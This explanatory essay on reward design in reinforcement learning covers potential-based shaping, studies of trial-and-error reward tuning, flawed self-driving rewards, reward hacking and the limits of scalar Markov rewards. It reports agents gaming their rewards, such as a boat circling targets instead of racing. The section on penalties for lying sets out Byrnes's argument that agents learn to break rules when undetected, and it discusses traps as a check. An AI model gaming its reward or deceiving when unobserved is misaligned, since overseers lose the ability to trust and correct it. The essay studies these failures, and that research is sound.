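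Patel's argument would be seriously weakened if a model that started with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 learned a long task from verdicts alone, about as efficiently as it could learn the task by prediction. The image classifier is a step toward such a result, but its task involves only one decision.

If a strong model learned as much from imitating its own successes as from reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation, that would be evidence against Millidge's account. His account also implies that a good starting model needs only a small change. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores in mathematics. If agents on day-long tasks needed large changes even when they often succeeded, pretraining would have supplied less of the skill than Millidge thinks.

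## Does a reward that is easier to learn from still describe the task?

Dividing the credit for an outcome more carefully doesn't change how the outcome is judged. Designers can also change the reward itself, and outside language models they usually do. The measure that matches a task exactly is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and agents learn slowly from it. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners therefore rarely use such measures and replace them with dense ones. The dense reward may describe a different task, so sparsity is a common cause of wrong rewards.

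### Earning more by never arriving

Suppose a robot stands five steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the robot walks straight to the goal, it receives the reward on its fifth step, so its discounted return from the start is 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6.

To speed up learning, a designer adds 1 point for every step that brings the robot closer. Walking straight to the goal now earns

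1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 14.5

But the robot can also step forward, step back and repeat this forever. It then earns 1 point on every other step:

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

Under the new reward, the best policy never reaches the goal. The designer could raise the goal's value to 50, just enough to make reaching it worthwhile. But if γ were 0.999, going back and forth would be worth about 500, and the designer would have to raise the goal's value again.

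In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is a guess at how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is then

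F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot's potential is minus the number of steps left, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward gives a bonus of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04. Stepping back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95.

Adding up the discounted bonuses over a whole attempt shows why going back and forth no longer pays:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

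Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the starting potential is left, and the robot's behaviour can't change that. Here it adds 5 to every return:

| Behaviour | Original reward | With 1 point per step closer | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 9.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 50.3 | 5.0 |
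| Stand still forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Walking to the goal again yields 9.6 more reward than the alternatives. Some steps of the loop still give a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

The bonus favours no policy, but it can still help the robot learn because it arrives early. A step in the right direction brings 1.04 immediately, so the robot doesn't have to reach the goal by chance before it learns anything. Klassen's proof also shows why the bonus doesn't change which action is best. In any state, the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s).

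The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. Every correct step would bring a total reward of 0, and every mistake would bring an immediate loss. For example, the robot would lose 0.19 if it stepped away from the goal at the start. But a designer who knew this value function would already have solved the task. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses this potential as a model for good step-by-step rewards in mathematical proofs. The potential would stay high while the proof was valid and drop sharply at the first error. The paper does not assume access to the true values, so it claims no formal guarantee for its own rewards.

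### What the guarantee covers

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses. They also proved that no other bonus based on the agent's moves between states is guaranteed to do this unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policies unchanged.

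The guarantee has conditions. If γ is 1, every attempt must eventually end. If attempts can end, every final state needs a potential of 0, because no later step would cancel a nonzero potential, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Suppose the designer gave a potential of 12 to a worthless exit next to the robot's starting point. Leaving through it would add 0.99 × 12, or about 11.9, which is more than the 9.6 for reaching the goal.

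A 2015 method was supposed to convert any reward into a potential-based one, leaving the best policy unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that later work showed the method could change the best policy. That later work proposed a simpler safeguard, shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

When its conditions hold, the guarantee lets designers use unreliable advice fairly safely. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to supply the potential, which can improve during training. If the model misjudges how close an agent is to its goal, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the same.

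Rewards that a language model writes freely have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay finishing the task. Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it endlessly, but can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose a one-off bonus of 0.5 lies on a detour that delays the robot's arrival by four steps. The robot loses only 0.38 in reward by arriving later, so it will take the detour.

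Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward whether or not that reward is right. If the Spanish assistant's reward is the exam result, a potential based on its student's estimated level may help it learn sooner how to get her through the exam. It would not make the exam a better measure of how at ease she is at dinner in Seville. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that a designer can get the same advantages by adding the potential to the learner's initial value estimates. The potential is therefore best understood as a hint that changes where the learner begins without changing its goal.

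The theorem also doesn't address how quickly an agent learns or whether it finds the best policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the theorem's guarantee. One likely reason is that engineers often have no exact task reward to preserve.

### Tuning a reward until it works

Without a guarantee, designers usually proceed by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and then edit the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

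Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in a version of the food-and-water world that Singh, Lewis and Barto used to search for good rewards. As before, the agent's true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, here out of 200. A reward function gives one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They left out functions that were obviously wrong, trained ten agents on each of the remaining 5,196, and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. Then they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again.

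When the discount factor γ went from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). Changing how strongly the agent adjusts its estimates after each step gave a correlation of 0.11. With one reward function, agents were fed on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but on only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

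A smaller test compared how 107 reward functions ranked under four learning algorithms. The rankings for PPO and a related algorithm, A2C, had a correlation of 0.25, and the correlation for every other pair was closer to zero. For both PPO and A2C, the best reward was the true score with no added hints.

A reward may work well because it suits the algorithm the designer happened to use. If a company tunes a reward for one algorithm and then switches to a better algorithm, the agent could behave worse. Comparisons between algorithms are also unfair if researchers tuned the reward for only one of them.

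### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to solve the same task in an hour. Each chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best could win a small bonus. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% shaped the reward.

Of the designers, 53% submitted a reward that described the wrong task. The food and water could be in any two corners of the grid, and the reward had to work for every placement. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only an easy layout would have missed many of the errors.

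The main cause was that most participants naturally rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards, without working out how much reward an agent would collect over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1. The same participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 to being both.

The best policy under these sensible-looking ratings is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 a step. Suppose an agent instead walks nine steps to the food at 0.3 a step, eats for ten steps at 1 a step, then gets thirsty and walks nine steps back at −1 a step. It earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step, even though it was lucky not to get thirsty on the way out.

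Tuning also made some rewards worse. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier written a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. When agents were trained with one such algorithm, one participant's discarded reward kept them fed for 138,092 steps, compared with 1,031 for the reward the participant submitted.

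The study covers only one tiny world and one hour of work, and professionals with more time would probably catch some of these mistakes. But the participants knew the true score exactly, which designers outside the laboratory rarely do. Even dense rewards that are not badly wrong can lead to worse final performance. In Vasan and colleagues' simulated reaching task, agents rewarded for closeness to the target learned sooner but ended up slower at the task.

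### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Similar mistakes occur in published research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These hints are bad advice in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

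Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine of the reward functions. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the car that crashed a higher return. This can easily happen when a function gives points for progress. If a full trip earns 100 points and a crash subtracts 20, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 30, while a parked car gets 0.

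They then asked how often a car could crash under each reward before it would score higher by staying parked. Suppose a car earns 100 points over a 10-kilometre trip and loses 150 if it crashes. A crash halfway leaves it with −100 points, which one successful trip offsets. Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than half its trips, or less than once every 15 kilometres. The penalty would have to be about 10 million points for driving to score higher only when the car averaged more than a million kilometres between crashes.

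Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety standards don't apply, and the others came from research projects, so we can infer little from them about the cars that companies now operate.

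One defence of these rewards is that a huge penalty would teach a beginner never to move, so it would stop improving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest either starting from a policy that already drives fairly well or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches require designers to write down the true reward separately from the help they give the learner. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied most closely explicitly separated the two. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

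### A boat that never finishes the race

Designers can also go wrong by adopting a score that already exists. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

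The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, but OpenAI describes them as the way the game kept score. Even a game's own score may therefore differ from what its players are trying to do.

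### Success by accident

Returning to a sparse reward for the final result would remove the loops, but it wouldn't guarantee the right behaviour. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal and Norouzi, 2019) gives the example of an agent that cannot see and must follow written directions through a maze, such as "Right, Up, Up, Right". The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, whether or not it followed the directions, and 0 otherwise.

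Two moves right and two moves up can be ordered in six ways. If no walls are in the way, all six reach the goal, but only one follows the directions. An agent that goes up twice and then right twice gets the full reward, and training makes it more likely to do so again. It has learned nothing about the words, so it will probably fail when the directions change.

The same thing can happen with questions about data. Agarwal and Norouzi trained a system to write small programs that answer questions from a table, such as which nation won the most silver medals. The system was rewarded for the right answer, in this case Nigeria. If Nigeria were also listed first, a program that always returned the country in the first row would earn the same reward as one that compared the silver medal counts.

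Their remedy was a second, learned reward that scored features of each successful attempt. They adjusted it so that an agent trained with it did well on a separate set of problems, where lucky shortcuts were less likely to work. The method improved on earlier results by a modest 1.2% and 2.4% on two standard tests, but it needs additional problems with known answers.

### Penalties for what somebody notices

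An agent is rewarded even when it succeeds by accident, and it can escape a penalty when it misbehaves. Steven Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. The same is true of any reward that depends on somebody or something noticing what the agent did.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point for telling a lie and loses 10 if it gets caught. If the chance of getting caught is q, its average score per lie is 1 − 10q. An agent that gets caught one time in five loses points by lying. But if it can tell which lies are hard to detect, it scores highest by telling only those with less than a 10% chance of discovery. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.1%, but it still doesn't reward honesty itself.

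In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues more broadly that no system catches every violation, so training rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently but rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" every time. He expects a capable agent to end up with the second motive.

One reply is to set traps, which are situations that falsely appear unmonitored to the agent. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doubts they would change the agent's goals. A prisoner caught trying to escape several times learns which attempts fail, but will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Another reply is that a learner should prefer the simpler rule. Byrnes answers that game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

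This is an argument about capable future agents rather than an experimental result, and Byrnes accepts that a particular training run might not find the dishonest strategy. The argument also depends on how well the agent can predict the checks. If inspections were unpredictable and penalties were high, lying would rarely benefit the agent. That may work for simple agents, but it becomes harder as agents get better at recognising when they are being tested.

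### When is a stand-in safe?

These failures raise the question of whether any proxy reward is completely safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

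where J is a policy's average return. Moving from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. It leaves out the kitchen, but it never scores a worse list above a better one.

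The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can vary its behaviour at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, so it scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days out of ten, so it scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, though the owner is much better off with the second.

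Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy reward is hackable. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward has a direction of policy change that raises its return fastest. Unless the two directions match, some small change to the policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return, which makes the proxy hackable.

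Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help, because these policies can still vary slightly in every direction. Allowing only a little randomness does not help either. This fits Ng and colleagues' result. A potential-based bonus passes the test because it adds the same amount to every policy's return and so keeps their ranking, while almost any other way of making a reward denser fails.

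### Why proxies still work

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever find the pair. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing reward that undervalues a policy that would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty. They also cite a 2022 study that trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

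A proxy can be reliable when the agent has only a few kinds of behaviour to choose from, and become unreliable when it gains more. Suppose the cleaning robot always cleans the kitchen, then the bedroom, then the attic, and can choose only when to stop. A proxy that counts only the attic works, because the attic is clean only when the whole house is. It gives one clean room the same score as two, but it never gives a worse result a higher score. If an update lets the robot choose its own route, it can clean only the attic and still get the full score from the same proxy.

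Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is a useful proxy that is unhackable even though it doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. A designer may still fail to find that proxy, and it may become hackable when more policies are added to the set.

The Spanish exam has the same weakness. The evidence that it measures Spanish well comes from ordinary courses, in which most teachers mix grammar, reading and conversation. That evidence is little reason to trust the exam when students learn by an unusual method that an assistant might find by searching through thousands.

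Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the work on AssistanceZero, builds this idea into a definition of reward hacking in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*. He judges an agent against a *reference policy*, which represents either the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward or the data a reward model learned from. This makes it easier to tell hacking from ordinary poor performance, since an agent can fall short of the best policy without exploiting anything.

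Developers can make a proxy safer by limiting how far training moves an agent from familiar behaviour, or by stopping training early. Byrnes credits such limits with preventing some strange results when developers train chatbots on human ratings. Skalse and colleagues advise developers to treat a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and to test that policy before using it.

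The limits can also rule out good new strategies, because those are unfamiliar too. AlphaGo could safely play a move that experts thought was a mistake because its reward, winning the game, remained correct however strangely it played. Exam results may not remain a reliable measure when a tutor teaches in an unusual way, so the developers of a tutor trained on them must either keep it close to ordinary teaching or find another way to check whether an unusual lesson has worked.

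## Can a single number express what is wanted?

Each reward that failed in the last few examples left something out, so a designer might hope to succeed by writing a more careful one. Under Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step, which implies that a suitable reward always exists. Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

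A goal here is a set of preferences between *histories*, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did. An agent can rarely choose its history outright, so the preferences must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. The hypothesis holds for a goal if some reward function ranks all these gambles in the same order as the person does.

### Five conditions on a preference

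Four of the conditions come from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s. The least controversial is *transitivity*, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

*Completeness* requires a person, for every pair of options, to prefer one or find both equally good. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy, which a person may be unable to rank at all. Being unable to rank two options is different from finding them equally good. Someone equally happy with an apple or a banana will take the banana if it comes with ten cents, but a judge torn between a just sentence and a merciful one would probably still be torn if the merciful one saved the court ten cents. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis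 has to give up goals that involve such incomparable values.

*Independence* requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C. A limit on an average can break this condition. Suppose a taxi firm wants to use as little energy as possible, provided its cars are on average no more than 5 minutes late. A car driven fast uses 10 units of energy and arrives 2 minutes late. A car driven slowly uses 4 units but arrives 8 minutes late, which exceeds the limit, so the firm prefers driving fast. Now suppose a random half of the trips are instead on an empty road, where every car uses 6 units and arrives on time. Driving fast now averages 8 units and 1 minute of lateness, while driving slowly averages 5 units and 4 minutes. Both meet the limit, so the firm now prefers driving slowly.

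*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A parent who thinks that no improvement to a journey is worth any extra risk to a child's life breaks this condition. To that parent, a dull, safe journey is worse than a pleasant one with no risk of a fatal crash, but better than a pleasant one with any risk at all, even one in a billion. No level of risk makes the two journeys equally good. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) call this kind of preference "Safety First" in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Most parents do take a small risk when they drive their children to the beach, and the paper accepts that such strict priorities may be uncommon in practice.

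The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, is about time. Let u be the value a person places on a history, and suppose the same step t comes before either of two histories, A and B. The condition is that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. A shared first step can shrink the difference between A and B, or remove it, but it cannot reverse it. A person who prefers paella to soup for dinner, except on days when she had paella for lunch, breaks this condition. So do many ordinary instructions if the agent's state leaves out the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it, and serving food only after washing one's hands.

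Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there is a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the latest observation and action, for which

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h, and the gamble with the higher average u is always the preferred one. They have also published the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The reward is unique except for its scale. Unlike the fixed γ in earlier examples, the discount may vary from step to step.

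The five conditions require only that a goal be consistent. A person who preferred more paperclips to fewer, whatever else happened, could satisfy them all.

Experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that real people are often inconsistent. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from her behaviour in pursuing it. This defence is reasonable if she would correct the inconsistency on reflection, but it does little to help a system that has to infer her goal from her behaviour.

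### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier approached the question from the designer's side. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. She might describe it in three ways:

- She could list the acceptable policies and reject all others.
- She could rank policies, perhaps calling some excellent, some adequate and some forbidden.
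- She could rank histories of a fixed length. For instance, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under 30 steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under 20.

Alice must then turn her description into a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the current state and action. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of description, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is to keep walking in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the walker's position.

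### *Tú* or *usted*

A smaller case shows why. The Spanish assistant can address its student with the informal *tú* or the formal *usted*, both meaning "you". Suppose it writes to her once every morning and once every evening, and she doesn't mind which word it uses as long as it uses the same one both times. The two states are morning and evening, and they alternate whatever the assistant writes.

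A Markov reward for this task consists of four numbers. Let a and b be the rewards for *tú* and *usted* in the morning, and c and d the rewards for *tú* and *usted* in the evening.

| Morning | Evening | Reward per day | If *tú* earns 1 and *usted* 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *tú* | *tú* | a + c | 2 |
| *usted* | *usted* | b + d | 0 |
| *tú* | *usted* | a + d | 1 |
| *usted* | *tú* | b + c | 1 |

The two consistent policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two mixed ones. Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, each earning the maximum, M. The mixed policies then also earn 2M between them. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns M and is optimal too. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies all the morning rewards by one factor and all the evening rewards by another.

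Accepting policies that are good rather than optimal would not help either, because the two consistent policies have the same combined total as the two mixed ones, so they cannot both beat both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues analyse the opposite case, in which the agent should act differently in the two states, and the same argument applies. Of the five conditions, the student's wish breaks the one about time, because *tú* in the evening is better after *tú* in the morning and worse after *usted*.

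Choosing a form for her and rewarding *tú* both times, as in the last column of the table, makes the best policy one she likes. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this always works for a single policy with a fixed action in each state, since one can reward exactly those actions. But the reward now ranks the two mixed policies, which she dislikes, above *usted* both times, which she would like as much as *tú* both times. Skalse and Abate consider the whole ranking important because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

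Some of the other counterexamples matter less. One requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches, which Bowling and colleagues don't count as a goal because it makes no difference to what happens. But the problem extends beyond a few contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and at nearly every setting they tried, they found sets that no reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the less often a reward could express them. Tasks that people want may be easier to express than random ones.

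### Adding memory

The *tú* problem disappears if the assistant's state includes the word it used last time. It can then earn 1 for repeating that word and 0 for changing it, which makes both consistent policies optimal. But this doubles the number of states from two to four. Remembering the last ten choices would multiply the number of states by 1,024, and the assistant would have to learn what to do in each.

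In principle, the condition about time is unnecessary if the reward can depend on everything that has happened. If a person's preferences meet the other four conditions, Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after history h as u(h, then t) − u(h), the amount by which the step improves the history. But over 3,600 messages, the choice between *tú* and *usted* alone allows more than 10¹⁰⁸³ histories. A designer could avoid valuing each step by rewarding the whole course only at the end, but that reward would be as sparse as the exam result.

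A *reward machine* keeps only the part of the past that affects the reward. It consists of a few stages and rules for moving between them when certain events occur, and the agent observes the current stage along with the ordinary state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who must collect gold or platinum and then reach a marketplace without stepping on a trap. Delivering gold earns 1 and delivering platinum earns 1.1, while doing the steps in the wrong order earns nothing. A successful trip can produce the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

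This reward describes the task better than one that ignores the order of events, but it is very sparse, so the miner faces the same problem as the agent in the corridor of doors. A designer could add a potential-based bonus for reaching each stage, which would help the miner learn without changing the task.

Someone also has to write the reward machine and supply a way to detect each event. *RM-VLM* (2026) presents a method for building these machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and connecting them to what the agent sees. An error in detecting the gold would still cause the machine to reward the wrong trips.

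### Several aims at once

The longest-running objection to the reward hypothesis is that people want several things at once. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and colleagues answered that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of aims. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no weighting can pick out some of the compromises people want.

Suppose the Spanish learner can take one of three courses, which would leave her with these scores out of 10:

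| Course | Grammar | Speaking | Weaker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Conversation | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she judges a course by her weaker score, the balanced one is best, but no weighted average ranks it first. With a weight of w on grammar and 1 − w on speaking, the balanced course always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. If a single Markov reward correctly ranks all policies by an objective that combines several rewards, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their worst score, by how many targets they meet, or by putting one aim strictly ahead of another.

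A single number can still express what is wanted in this example, because the agent could receive the learner's weaker score as a reward on the last day of her course. The problem comes from adding up separate rewards for grammar and speaking along the way. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) offers another solution, replacing the usual sum with other running calculations. A running minimum, for example, requires the agent to remember only one number. The method does not cover the median, which a program cannot work out from a fixed amount of stored information.

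Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Pain needs an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could combine them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) also criticises the reward hypothesis but concedes that having several drives does not refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and the state can record which is urgent. The best reward in Singh's food-and-water world did this by assigning one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. The 2025 paper argues instead that drives break the independence condition when they work as minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise.

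A more practical argument for separate rewards is that people change their minds. If the learner cancels her exam, an assistant that has learned to predict grammar and speaking scores separately can switch courses at once, whereas one that has learned only a weighted total may have to start learning again. Vamplew and colleagues add that separate scores help people find out afterwards which trade-off caused a bad decision. Both are good reasons to keep the scores separate even when a weighted sum would describe the goal correctly.

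### Limits and strict priorities

Another way to handle several aims is to maximise one reward while keeping another within a limit, as the taxi firm does. Its best policy is to drive fast on a random half of its trips and slowly on the rest. On average, the cars then use 7 units of energy and arrive exactly 5 minutes late.

The firm could try to turn this into one reward by subtracting the energy used and a penalty of λ for each minute of lateness. A fast trip then earns −10 − 2λ and a slow one −4 − 8λ. If λ is below 1, the cars should always drive slowly, and if it is above 1, they should always drive fast. At exactly 1, both kinds of trip earn −12, and so does any mixture of them. No value of λ makes the half-and-half policy better than the other two. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that the right penalty would solve such problems the "scalarization fallacy". Special algorithms can solve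 them, but the best policy may have to act at random and may depend on where the agent starts.

Bowling and colleagues respond that goals with such limits do not always count as consistent in their sense, because they can violate both independence and continuity. The firm's limit is slightly odd, since an average delay of 4.9 minutes carries no penalty and one of 5.1 is unacceptable. If the firm really minds each minute that passengers wait, it can use an ordinary reward that penalises every minute of waiting.

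Strict priorities are easier to handle. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a goal that violates only continuity can still be expressed as a list of rewards in order of importance. "Safety First" needs two rewards. The agent first minimises the chance of disaster, then uses the ordinary reward only to break ties between policies. In the finite environments they study, with suitable discounting, some best policy always takes one fixed action in each state, as with a single reward.

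A penalty is not quite equivalent to a strict priority. If the penalty for a disaster is 10 million points, the agent should still accept an extra risk of disaster of up to one in 10 million to gain one more point of ordinary reward. But a taxi that gave safety strict priority would stay in the depot if that were even slightly safer than driving. Exact ties on the first reward are also rare when an agent has to estimate probabilities, so the second reward might hardly ever affect its choices. Some algorithms therefore allow a little slack in the more important reward.

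### Risk and permission

Skalse and Abate consider two further kinds of goal, one of which is caution. Many people would rather have a certain 5 points than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by valuing each additional point less than the one before. If the value of a total is its square root, the certain 5 points are worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

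A Markov reward can't express this kind of caution in general, because the value of a point depends on how many the agent already has. With a square-root utility, the first 5 points are worth 2.24, but the next 5 are worth only 0.93. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order can differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so neither can be a more cautious version of the other. They note an exception for environments in which each state can be reached by only one route, since the current state then determines the agent's history.

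*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also uses memory, adding a running total of reward to the agent's state. This turns some goals about risk and limits back into ordinary reward problems, but the agent then has to learn how to act in each situation at each level of the total.

The other kind of goal concerns what an agent could do, rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which a robot can obey without ever going back. A penalty for entering the pantry would express this instruction in a house where the pantry door locks behind the robot, but not in one where the pantry is safe and the cellar door locks. Skalse and Abate prove that for any one known environment, some ordinary reward expresses such a goal, but that no single reward does so in all environments unless the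 goal doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

A designer could include in the robot's state whether it has a way back, and reward it when it does, but this would have to be determined in each new house. The effort may be worthwhile, because a robot trained in a simulator that understates the danger would be safer if it also avoided places that could easily lead to an accident.

Other ways of stating goals also have gaps. Temporal logic, which describes the order in which events should happen, can express the *tú* task. But *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that temporal logic can't express some rankings that a Markov reward can. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare eleven ways of representing goals and rate eight as more expressive than Markov reward. They also stress that expressiveness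 is only one consideration. Markov rewards are appealing largely because a program can use them to work out the value of a state one step at a time.

### Whether a reward exists, and whether anyone can find it

These results all concern whether a suitable reward exists. Vamplew and colleagues point out that even if one does, it may not be feasible to design. Describing a squirrel as maximising a reward for survival, for instance, does not tell an engineer how to design a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, and that agents will therefore always optimise a proxy.

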